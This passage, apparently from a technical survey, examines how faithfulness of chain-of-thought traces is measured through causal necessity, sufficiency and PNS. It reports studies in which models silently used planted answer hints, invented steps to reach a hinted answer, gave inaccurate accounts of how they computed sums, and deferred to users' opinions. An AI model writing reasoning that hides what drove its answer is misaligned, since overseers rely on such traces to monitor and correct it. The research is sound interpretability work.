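DeYoung and colleagues saw measuring faithfulness as an open problem, and their scores turned out to be easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) inflated them by adding an algorithm that detects which kind of input the model has received. On reports of medical trials, this raised the combined score for randomly chosen words from −0.16 to 0.50, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same. An input with most of its text missing looks unusual, so a system can treat it differently without changing how it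 handles ordinary text.

### Completeness and the unmentioned hint

Jia and colleagues also require completeness, which means that the question adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known. They express this through mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(question; answer | trace) = H(answer | trace) − H(answer | question, trace) ≈ 0

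Suppose a model receives the triangle problem many times, half of them with a hint that the perimeter is 32 cm. The model writes the same trace every time, but answers 30 cm without the hint and 32 cm with it. The trace alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. The prompt removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between prompt and answer, given the trace, is 1 bit, and the trace is incomplete. Jia and colleagues treat this as the standard case of a direct route from question to answer.

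The equation shows that sufficiency implies completeness, even though they describe these two properties and necessity as logically independent. Entropy is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(answer | trace). If the trace settles the answer, both are zero and the trace is complete. A complete trace need not be sufficient, however. If a model answers at random whatever the question, the question adds no information about the answer beyond what the trace gives, so the trace is complete even though it doesn't help predict the answer.

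This link causes a problem in cases with hints. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, the model copies the false sum into its last step, so the trace now ends with 32 cm. The trace therefore predicts the answer perfectly, which makes it sufficient on the informational reading and complete by the formula, even though it never mentions the hint. It fails Barez and colleagues' stricter condition that a trace disclose every critical cause, because it doesn't report that the hint had an effect. The formula only tests whether the trace carries that effect.

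Experiments that Barez and colleagues review suggest that the difference matters in practice. When researchers put an explicit answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, the prompt included a hint that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. The model worked backwards and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. A reader could follow the derivation to the model's answer, but would wrongly expect the model to answer 4 without the hint.

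### Training traces to support predictions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turn that expectation into a training signal. A model answers pairs of questions that differ only in a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue together with the first model's trace and answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. Training rewards traces that lead to a correct prediction. Traces can earn this reward consistently only if they describe a cue's influence when it changed the answer and not when it had no influence.

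When a trace misleads the simulator, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the rewritten trace more likely and the original less likely. Hase and Potts also ran a simulator that was given the question and answer but not the trace. The difference between the two simulators' results measures the trace's contribution, and a trace that only repeats the answer contributes nothing.

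They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on four datasets. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A score that balances detections against false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points across the four datasets. The simulator's performance without traces hardly changed, so the improvement came from the traces.

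In one example, a woman ate the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model wrote that the act was minor and probably acceptable, and answered no. This reasoning was enough to predict the answer. After training, the model wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust to the user's opinion, and again answered no. From this second piece of reasoning, a reader can also predict what the model would have answered if the user had not given an opinion.

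The gains were much smaller when the second question differed in ways other than a cue. Hase and Potts had a model write variations, such as the same question about a different substance, and the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. The trace's own contribution grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 on a dataset of questions about justice. On the other two datasets, the model's answers became easier to predict from earlier answers, but the traces did not help more than before. Training raised Qwen3-235B's balanced score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect.

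A further experiment by Hase and Potts offers a possible explanation. They moved the cue into the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it had not seen. The model could only guess which cue to write about, and when it guessed wrong, the trace did not help the simulator. No trace of reasonable length can prepare a reader for every change to a question, so whether a trace is sufficient for a reader depends on which of the model's answers the reader wants to predict.

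The training also does not show whether the model uses the new sentences. The statement that the model deferred to the user appears in a rewritten trace because it helps the simulator. Hase and Potts tested whether such statements are accurate, and the low rate of false alarms suggests that most are, but testing whether the answer depends on them would require intervening on the trace.

### Traces that state the answer

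The main objection to sufficiency is that it is too easy to satisfy. The trace "the perimeter is 30 cm" leaves no uncertainty about the answer. If a model tends to copy a stated answer, as Garcia found with small models, inserting this trace will also make P(a | do(trace)) high. PS will be high too, since the trace will produce the right answer where the model would otherwise have failed. A rationalisation that ends by stating the answer also passes, whatever comes before the last line.

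In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already treated this as a confounder in measurement. In their terms, an explanation leaks if a simulator can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. Jia and colleagues require almost exactly this property, which they call sufficiency. Hase and colleagues did not consider leaking explanations bad. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

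To remedy this, they separate the explanations that leak from those that don't. They measure how much the explanations in each group improve the simulator's accuracy compared with seeing the question alone, then average the two results with equal weight. If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score, so the score is unreliable. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a related concern that frequent leakage can undo the effect of the averaging.

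The adjustment also doesn't penalise reasoning written to fit an answer. Hase and colleagues found that explanations written with an answer given scored higher than explanations written from the question alone. Their best method, which generated an explanation for every possible answer and had a classifier choose among them, scored about as well as human explanations.

### Removing the answer and testing prefixes

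Researchers can instead cut a long trace off before the answer appears. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weaker models opening parts of each trace, in increasing lengths, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They then averaged the models' accuracy over all lengths. This average is high for a trace that states the answer in its first line and low for one that is useless until its last line.

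To check for such traces, Roytburg and colleagues recomputed the average using only the parts that came before the correct answer first appeared. They had collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. The models' rankings with and without the stated answers had an average correlation of 0.84, so early statements of the answer do not explain most of the differences between models. Every model's score could still have dropped a good deal without changing the rankings much. The rankings also show that solving problems well and explaining them well are different skills, since GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th for how much its traces helped.

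Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning that Travels* that letting a weaker model continue the reasoning makes a large difference to what such tests measure. They cut each trace into ten segments and gave the weaker model progressively more of it, either requiring an answer at once or letting the model add its own reasoning first.

AIME is a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point. The earlier text was therefore seldom enough by itself to give the answer, though it may often have been enough for a model that could finish the reasoning.

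The pattern differed on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, 64% of first correct answers in the immediate condition came before the trace stated the answer. The weaker models differed in accuracy even before they saw any of the trace, which suggests that some of them knew many of the answers. On logic puzzles with many-part solutions, weaker models that had to answer at once had seen an average of 83% of the parts when they first got the whole solution right, compared with 38% when they could reason further.

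The probability of sufficiency (PS) can partly separate the trace's help from the weaker model's own ability. SmolLM3-3B solved 40% of the AIME problems with its own reasoning, and Qwen3-4B solved 70%. Complete traces brought the weaker models almost level with the models that wrote them. If SmolLM3-3B reaches 70% with Qwen3-4B's traces, the traces let it solve at least 30 of every 60 problems it would otherwise have failed, so PS for correct answers is at least 0.50. But the complete traces include the answer, so copying could account for all of that figure. Applying the same calculation to only the text before the answer would be a better test of the reasoning.

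*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* presents a measure called coverage. A grading model judges on a scale of 0 to 4 whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the trace to the output without adding any non-trivial step. A bare answer should score 0 because it contains none of the steps. Five models scored between 95% and 99% of the maximum on hard questions they had answered correctly, and deleting paragraphs from their traces lowered the scores. The paper treats coverage as distinct from faithfulness.

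That distinction is needed because a model can write a full argument after its answer is settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model's internal activations indicated an answer with when the trace stated it. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the most common mismatch was that the model kept writing out reasoning after it had committed to an answer. The measure tracks only when the model commits, and could miss an answer represented in a more complicated way. Where the measure is right, a prefix can contain everything a reader needs to work out the answer, without stating it, and still have been written too late to affect the model's answer.

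A trace can be enough for a reader to reach the answer even if it describes a method the model didn't use. Barez and colleagues recount a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. If the model had written that description as its trace, a reader would still get 95 from it after an experimenter deleted the final sum.

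## The view that both are required, and the joint probability

A trace can pass a test of sufficiency even if it describes a method the model didn't use. The bank's trace passes a test of necessity even though it leaves out the postcode. People who require both properties want necessity to rule out rationalisations and sufficiency to rule out gaps.

Yu and colleagues add a practical reason to avoid needless steps, which take time and computing power. They illustrate the combinations with the problem of computing 99² + 99 + 1 mentally. A sufficient but unnecessary trace reaches 9,901 with redundant steps, while a necessary but insufficient trace leaves out part of the reasoning and fails to reach the right answer. They use the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to find traces with both properties.

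### What the joint probability counts

Tian and Pearl give a formula that relates PNS, the share of all cases in which the model answers a only with the trace, to PN and PS:

PNS = P(T = 1, A = a) × PN + P(T = 0, A ≠ a) × PS

Suppose a coin toss decides which of the 100 cases in the opening example get their trace. On average, 37.5 cases then have a trace and the answer a, and 27.5 have no trace and a different answer. The formula gives 0.375 × 0.47 + 0.275 × 0.64, which is 0.35. Counting the cases directly gives the same value.

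Under the full form of exogeneity, PN and PS each equal PNS divided by a rate that is at most 1, so neither can be lower than PNS. A PNS of 0.9 therefore guarantees that both are at least 0.9. High PN and PS do not guarantee a high PNS, however. If a model answers a only with the trace in 50 of 100 cases and only without it in the other 50, PN and PS are both 1, but PNS is 0.5. A low PNS can also mean that the model would often have answered a either way, because those cases do not count toward PNS.

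PNS has the advantage of always being defined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a man with bad credit who is refused a loan. The PS of his gender is undefined, because it concerns women with bad credit who get the loan, and the model in the example contains none. Similarly, if a language model always answers *a* without a trace, the PS of the trace is undefined because there are no cases without it that end in another answer, while its PNS is 0.

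PNS protects against gaps in the trace less well than the argument for it implies. Suppose the bank's model declines the loan with its full trace and approves it with no trace. At temperature zero, PNS for that application is 1, even though the trace omits the postcode, which the model can read in the application. PNS measures what the model does with the trace and the question together, so it doesn't test whether the trace is sufficient for a reader who relies on it, which was the concern behind the argument for sufficiency. Jia and colleagues' additional requirement of completeness would catch the omission.

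### The range that two rates allow

Let p₁ be the rate of a with the trace and p₀ the rate without it. Under exogeneity, an experimenter can estimate both. Every case that PNS counts has the answer a with the trace, so PNS can't exceed p₁. Every such case also has a different answer without the trace, so PNS can't exceed 1 − p₀ either. And at least p₁ − p₀ of the cases must depend on the trace, as with correct answers earlier. Together:

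max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

With p₁ = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.45, PNS lies between 0.30 and 0.55. The table shows the original 100 cases between the two extremes. All three columns give the same p₁ and p₀.

| Kind of case | Lowest PNS | Original example | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| a either way | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| a only with the trace | 30 | 35 | 55 |
| a only without the trace | 0 | 5 | 25 |
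| never a | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The difference between the rates is fixed at 0.30, so for every case in which the trace prevents a, there must be another in which it causes a. PNS is therefore 0.30 plus the share of cases in which the trace prevents a.

Tian and Pearl derived these limits by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values a quantity can take under fixed constraints. They show that tightening the limits requires further data or assumptions. The limits matter when only the rates are known, as with most published comparisons of accuracy. On the algebra problems in Lanham and colleagues' study, accuracy was 28% without a trace and 43% with one, so PNS for correct answers could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.43. On the logic questions, accuracy was 42% without a trace and 43% with one, so PNS could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.43.

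Transcripts in which the model chose whether to write a trace can mislead when used alone, but they can help narrow the range from the experiment. In the earlier example, the model wrote a trace and answered a in 38 of 100 cases, and wrote none and gave another answer in 11. PNS is the probability that the model would answer a with a trace and give another answer without one, so every such case must be in one of these two groups. PNS therefore can't exceed 0.38 + 0.11 = 0.49, which narrows the range from 0.30–0.55 to 0.30–0.49.

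### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the trace never prevents an answer the model would have given without it. Under this assumption, the third row of the table is zero, so PNS equals p₁ − p₀, or 0.30. If the assumption is false, PNS is still at least p₁ − p₀, as Tian and Pearl point out.

Traces often violate the monotonicity assumption. When Lanham and colleagues let a model reason before completing a text, accuracy fell from 71% to 66%, so the trace must have changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 5% of the questions. Monotonicity also can't hold for every answer if traces ever change the model's answer, because a trace that moves the model from b to a has prevented b. Anyone who assumes monotonicity therefore has to choose an answer, usually the correct one, and claim that traces never lead the model away from it.

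Transcripts in which the model decides when to write a trace allow a partial test of monotonicity. If monotonicity holds, the overall rate of a in those transcripts must lie between p₀ and p₁. In the example above, the overall rate is 0.69, which is between 0.45 and 0.75. The data pass the test even though the trace prevents a in five cases, so the test can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it.

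González and Nori also rely on monotonicity to test how well models reason about facts such as divisibility. They asked models ordinary questions and counterfactual ones, such as whether a number would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3, then calculated PN and PS from the replies and compared them with the true values. For divisibility, GPT-4's replies gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, close to the true values of 1 and 0.50. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost perfect on the ordinary questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong. On two other problems, about sums of integers and sharing sweets, none of the three models tested matched both true values.

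A model could get every value right in this test even if its written traces had no influence on its answers. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly applies necessity and sufficiency to the core meaning of a question rather than to the trace.

However, one of González and Nori's checks shows that errors in the counterfactual answers can distort estimates of PN, which is a risk for anyone who uses these formulas on traces. When they changed 5% of the true counterfactual answers at random, the estimated PN for divisibility fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. At 20%, it became negative, which is impossible for a probability. Under monotonicity, PN is the overall rate of the effect minus its rate with the cause removed, all divided by the rate at which cause and effect occur together. Only 66 of the 400 numbers (0.165) are divisible by 6, and all 66 are divisible by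 3. With perfect data, PN is (0.165 − 0)/0.165, or 1. With 5% errors it is about (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or 0.70, and with 20% errors it is about −0.21. An experiment on traces would be just as sensitive to errors if the answer of interest were as rare.

### How two random runs are paired

For a model sampled at a temperature above zero, PNS depends on how the run with the trace is linked to the run without it, which the two rates don't determine. In the earlier example of a single question, the rates are 0.75 with the trace and 0.45 without it. We can imagine that the program picks the answer by drawing a number u, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the trace, it outputs a when u is below 0.75. The table gives three ways to link this run to the run without the trace.

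| Number used without the trace | Output is a without the trace when | PNS |
|---|---|---|
| The same u | u is below 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A fresh number, v | v is below 0.45 | 0.41 |
| The same u, with the order reversed | u is above 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the answer depends on the trace only when u falls between 0.45 and 0.75. The second row is the case of independent runs described earlier. In the third, most values of u that produce a without the trace would not have produced it under the first rule. Every row gives the same two rates, so more runs with or without the trace can't show which row is right.

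Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can make the same predictions for every possible intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular run. A language model specifies the probability of each next token but not how the program uses those probabilities to choose one. The method of choosing doesn't matter for how an intervention changes how often each outcome occurs, but a counterfactual about one run depends on it.

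Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat the sampler as part of the causal model to find out what a language model would have written after a change to its text. The sampler becomes a fixed function of two inputs, the token probabilities and random noise. They change the text, keep the noise from the original run and let the model continue. In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If they replace "blue" with "purple" and sample with new noise, the model continues with an unrelated remark. If they keep the original noise, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender, and the sentence keeps its structure.

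Both groups use the Gumbel-Max method. For every possible token, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position so they can recreate the random numbers later. Ravfogel and colleagues start from existing text and infer random numbers that could have produced it.

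Gumbel-Max is counterfactually stable, which means the sampler switches to another token only if that token has gained probability relative to the original choice. For example, if the sampler picked token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and token B had 0.4, it must pick A again after the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3.

This property has a large effect on PNS. Suppose a and b are the only possible answers, and the trace raises the probability of a from 0.45 to 0.75 and lowers that of b from 0.55 to 0.25. If the sampler picks a without the trace, it must also pick a with the trace under the same noise. The trace therefore never prevents a, so PNS is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Choosing Gumbel-Max here has the same effect as assuming monotonicity. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the related observation that this method always raises the counterfactual probability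 of the token the model originally chose.

The method therefore favours scenarios in which little changes, and researchers have to justify that choice on other grounds. Ravfogel and colleagues cite its simplicity and the long use of similar models in research on human decisions, but they acknowledge that other forms of noise are possible. Chatzi and colleagues also note that stability is no longer guaranteed when a system discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as many do.

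Chatzi and colleagues explain that when a trace is deleted, using the same random seed for both runs is not enough to make the two answers share noise, because inputs of different lengths put the random number generator out of step. If a trace takes 200 tokens, the answer begins at position 201 with the trace and at position 1 without it, so the experimenter has to line the answers up deliberately. Running the model twice without this step gives independent draws, which correspond to the value of 0.41. Unless experimenters who report PNS at a positive temperature state how they paired the runs, readers can trust only the range from 0.30 to 0.55.

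### Yu and colleagues' pruning method

Yu and colleagues presented the most direct application of PNS to traces at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They define the probabilities for a correct answer y, and they apply them at two levels. PS applies to the whole trace S:

PS = P(A under do(S) = y | A ≠ y, with the trace missing or incorrect)

This is the chance that inserting S would turn a wrong answer into the right one. PN applies to a single step. Given that the model answered y with S, it is the chance that the answer would no longer be y if an experimenter replaced step t with a faulty one and let a model write the rest. Call the altered trace S′. The PNS of step t is then:

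PNS = P(A under do(S) = y, A under do(S′) ≠ y)

In general, this value has the same problems as any other PNS, and two rates give only a range. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by considering traces that always succeed. If the model gives the right answer every time it has S, the first half of the joint event is certain, and only the second half matters:

PNS = 1 − P(A = y | do(S′))

The limits derived above give the same result. When p₁ = 1, both limits equal 1 − p₀, so the PNS is 1 − p₀. This requires neither monotonicity nor a rule for pairing the runs. If the altered trace still leads to the right answer 20% of the time, the PNS of the step is 0.8.

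The pruning algorithm takes a question, its correct answer, a trace and a threshold. It works as follows.

1. Run the model with the full trace. If the answer is wrong, the trace is not sufficient and the algorithm leaves it unpruned.
2. Take the steps in order. For each one, generate an alternative step that differs from it in meaning.
3. Have a model continue from the alternative several times.
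4. Have a validation model score each altered trace.
5. Subtract the average score from 1 to get the estimated PNS. Keep the step if the estimate is above the threshold, and drop it otherwise.

Yu and colleagues generated alternatives in three ways. In direct rollout, the same model writes the replacement from the preceding steps. In prompt-based rollout, it also receives an instruction to avoid the meaning of the original step. In external rollout, different models write the original trace and the replacements. These are the results for direct rollout with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model:

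| Dataset | Tokens before and after | Steps before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8k (school word problems) | 113.8 → 26.6 | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 109.2 → 90.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 281.8 → 169.4 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 531.3 → 522.7 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

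The method removed about three quarters of the text on the school problems while accuracy rose, but it removed less than 2% on AIME. This is probably partly because five in six of the original AIME traces led to wrong answers, so the algorithm had few traces to prune. With DeepSeek models in the external setup, the average AIME trace shrank by almost half, from 3,052.5 tokens to 1,639.3, and accuracy before pruning was 79.2%.

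The accuracy figures in the table don't show that the model had improved at solving problems, because the algorithm received the correct answers as input. Yu and colleagues tested for improvement separately by using pruned traces to teach models. With a few pruned examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3 used 52.2 tokens per school problem instead of 157.3, and its accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.9%. But Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 was lower with pruned examples (81.2%) than with ordinary ones (84.0%).

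They also trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 traces, in either full or pruned form. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 85.8% on MATH-500 before this training, 59.8% after training on the full traces and 86.7% after training on the pruned ones. The version trained on pruned traces also used 41% fewer tokens than the original model. With a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the full traces gave higher accuracy, 81.6% against 78.2%, but the pruned ones gave much shorter solutions. Pruning by PNS seems to be a good way to shorten traces, with mixed effects on accuracy.

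### Whether the score measures faithfulness

Yu and colleagues describe their pruned traces as faithful as well as minimal, but their method scores traces against the correct answer y, while faithfulness concerns whatever answer the model gave. A trace that leads to a wrong answer fails at the first stage, so its steps get no score. In the triangle problem with the false hint, the model answers 32 cm, so the algorithm would set the trace aside, even though this is the kind of trace an auditor would most want to examine. The score also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. If one altered trace leads to the wrong answer 17 and another to 25, both count as failures, although the model's own answer has changed.

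A high score means a step helps the model get the right answer. That suits cutting costs, but the pruned text is a poor record of the original run. If the model wrote eight steps and the algorithm kept two, a reader of those two can't tell what the other six contributed when the model first answered. The model might also reach the same answer from the short text by a different route.

The score is not quite an estimate of PNS for the correct answer either. The formula uses the rate at which altered traces lead to the right answer, but the validation model scores their coherence and logical integrity as well as whether the answer is correct. Suppose all ten altered traces reach the right answer through clumsy reasoning, and the validation model gives each a score of 0.3. PNS should be 0, because the answer never changed. The estimate is 0.7 instead, so the algorithm could keep a step that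 made no difference to the answer.

The choice of replacement has a similar effect. The definition compares a correct step with a faulty one, but in the experiments a model writes a new continuation that must differ in meaning from the original. If the new continuation is a valid alternative solution, the estimate measures how easily the model can do without the step, even though an error in that step might still have made the answer wrong. If every good solution needs the original idea, forbidding that idea makes the step look necessary, even if the model would have recovered the idea had the step simply been deleted.

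The formula also requires a trace that always leads to the right answer, but the first stage of the algorithm only checks whether it did so once. Yu and colleagues list both a temperature of 0.6 and greedy decoding, the equivalent of temperature zero, among their settings. One run is enough with greedy decoding, but with sampling, a trace that succeeds only 75% of the time will usually pass the check. If the altered trace succeeds 45% of the time, the formula then gives 0.55, the highest value that the two rates allow, when the true value could be as low as 0.30.

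To connect this check to PS, Yu and colleagues try to prove that a trace has a PS of 1 exactly when it always leads to the right answer. A trace that always succeeds does have a PS of 1, because it also succeeds in the cases where the model would otherwise have failed. But the converse doesn't follow, because a PS of 1 covers only those cases. For the remaining cases, they assume that a correct trace will "robustly produce" the right answer, which is part of what they set out to prove.

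The right-hand column of the earlier table is a counterexample. Without the trace, the model answers wrongly in 55 of 100 cases. The trace corrects all 55, so PS is 1, but it also makes 25 right answers wrong, so the model succeeds with the trace in only 75 cases. Assuming monotonicity would make the proof valid by ruling out those 25 cases, but the point of considering traces that always succeed was to avoid that assumption.

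The formula can still hold despite the error. Under exogeneity, PNS equals PS × (1 − p₀), so a PS of 1 makes PNS equal 1 − p₀, even if the trace sometimes fails. In the counterexample, PNS and 1 − p₀ are both 0.55. The formula requires PS and PNS to compare the trace with the same alternative. For PS, Yu and colleagues compare the whole trace with a missing or incorrect one, but for PNS they compare it with a trace altered at one step. A trace might correct every failure that occurs without any reasoning but not every failure that occurs after the fifth step is changed.

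They also report that the average PNS of the steps rose after pruning, which they take as confirmation that the remaining steps matter more. But some rise is almost guaranteed, because the algorithm removes the steps with the lowest estimates. A different test of the remaining steps would give better evidence, for example one that uses the model's own answers without a validation model.

### Dividing PNS between direct and mediated routes

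The joint probability treats the trace as the cause. An experimenter can instead take something in the question as the cause and ask whether its influence passes through the trace. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (Kawakami and Tian, 2024) provides the mathematics for this. The paper applies it to a psychology dataset, but a trace can serve as the mediator, a variable through which a cause can act on an outcome.

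Suppose a hint in the prompt is the cause and the hinted answer, a, is the outcome. The total PNS is the share of questions on which the model answers a with the hint and something else without it. To divide this total, take the trace that the model wrote with the hint and paste it after the prompt without the hint. If the model now answers a, the trace was enough to carry the hint's influence, and the case belongs to the natural indirect PNS. If it doesn't, the influence needed the hint itself in the prompt, and the case belongs to the natural direct PNS. Each case in the total falls into one of these groups, so:

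total PNS = natural direct PNS + natural indirect PNS

If the hint changes the answer on 40 of 100 questions and the pasted trace reproduces the hinted answer on 30 of those 40, the indirect part is 0.30 and the direct part is 0.10, so three quarters of the hint's influence passes through the trace. These proportions are never negative because they come from dividing up a set of cases. Older measures of direct and indirect effects compare averages, in which opposite effects can cancel, so their proportions can be negative.

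At temperature zero, an experimenter can find both parts by making the three runs for each question. When only rates are available, Kawakami and Tian need further assumptions, including a form of monotonicity and that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome.

A third quantity, the controlled direct PNS, can detect an influence that the bank's trace omits. To measure it, an experimenter holds the mediator fixed and changes the cause. Here, that means keeping the trace about income and debts word for word and changing only the postcode in the application. If the model declines the loan with one postcode and approves it with the other, the postcode has an influence that bypasses the trace. The PNS of the trace was 1 for the same application and did not reveal this influence.

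Knowing the route doesn't establish that the trace describes it accurately. If the model copies the false sum of 32 cm into its trace without saying so, the case would probably still count as indirect. Kawakami and Tian's definition also assigns the whole case to the indirect route whenever the pasted trace is enough by itself, even if the hint in the prompt would have produced the same answer alongside the trace that the model writes without a hint.

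## How redundant causes defeat each criterion

A hint in the prompt and the trace a model writes in response to it may each be enough to produce the same answer. In that case, the answer stays the same if an experimenter removes only one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this difficulty with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and the rocks shatter it. Either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one throw at a time therefore leads to the conclusion that neither rock made a difference, which Mueller calls uncomfortable.

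In overdetermination, two or more causes are present, and each is enough by itself to produce the effect. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

Mueller writes about the internal components of neural networks, where researchers have already found preemption. Some components contribute little until an experimenter disables another one, and then take over its function. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that when components have similar effects, those effects more often add up, so that removing any one component has a measurable effect. Mueller also says that removing components one at a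 time would reveal the preempting cause, but this is true only if the backup is weaker than the original. Billy's rock is a perfect backup, so the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw.

### Five ways to answer 17 × 6

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 6 in 100 different wordings, at temperature zero. In its trace, the model writes that ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, and 60 + 42 = 102. The direct route is recall, since the model may have seen the product so often in training that it can answer from the question alone.

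The model could arrive at 102 in at least five ways. It may be unable to recall the product and depend entirely on the trace. It may use both the trace and recall when either would have been enough. It may take the answer from the trace but could have recalled it otherwise. It may need both, for instance if the trace contains only "seven sixes are 42, now add the tens" and the model has to get the other 60 from the question. Or it may recall 102 without using the trace, in which case the trace is a rationalisation.

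We have to stipulate which of these happens, because using the usual terms means assuming an answer. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) mentions the common definition of overdetermination as two or more distinct sets of causes that are each sufficient, and objects that this usage is not neutral between theories of causation. To say that the trace and recall overdetermine the answer is to count the trace as a cause, but under a deletion test it would not be one.

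Suppose the direct route works for 90 of the 100 wordings, and the trace is the only route for the other 10. The experimenter runs every wording with and without the trace.

| How the model gets 102 | PN | P(a given do(trace)) | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either route suffices | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Trace, with direct route as backup | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
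| Direct route, trace ignored | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If either route suffices, the model answers 102 on all 100 wordings with the trace and on 90 without it. Removing the trace makes 10 of the 100 correct answers wrong, so PN is 0.1. Adding it back corrects all 10 of those errors, so PS is 1. The answer depends on the trace for 10 of the 100 wordings, so PNS is 0.1.

If the model needs both, it answers 102 for 90 of the 100 wordings with the trace and for none without it. Every correct answer depended on the trace, so PN is 1. Adding the trace corrects 90 of the 100 failures, so PS is 0.9, and PNS is also 0.9. PN and PNS are far higher than in the two rows above, even though the trace was enough by itself in those rows and is not enough here.

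PN and PS differ so much for redundant routes because they cover different cases. Tian and Pearl note that under exogeneity and monotonicity, PS equals what Cheng, who studied how people judge causes, called causal power, meaning the effect of a cause after "suppressing all other causes". Here, PS covers only the 10 wordings for which recall fails. PN also covers the 90 for which recall works, and these largely determine its value. Tian and Pearl also mention that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if the defendant's action made the harm more than twice as likely. In the backup case, the answer 102 is only 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely with the trace as without it. The trace would therefore fail the courts' test, even though it produced all 100 answers.

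The rows for "either route suffices" and "direct route as backup" are identical because all four scores depend only on the model's answers with and without the trace, and those answers are the same in both cases. The scores therefore can't be used to tell which route produced an answer when both were available.

The ignored trace's scores differ from those of the redundant ones only because of the 10 wordings for which recall fails, so the difference gives no information about the other 90. Preemption can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose the model recalls 102 whenever it can and uses the trace only for the 10 wordings where recall fails. The trace then produces 10 of the 100 answers, compared with all 100 in the backup case. But in both cases the model answers 102 for all 100 wordings with the trace and for 90 without it, so PN is 0.1, PS is 1 and PNS is 0.1. The scores therefore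 don't show whether the model used the trace for every wording or ignored it for 90 of them.

### When the direct route always works

As recall improves, even the 10 informative wordings disappear. Let d be the share of wordings for which the direct route works. If either route suffices, PN and PNS both equal 1 − d, so they fall from 0.1 to 0.01 as d rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and reach zero when recall never fails. This is the limiting case:

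| How the model gets 102 | PN | P(a given do(trace)) | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
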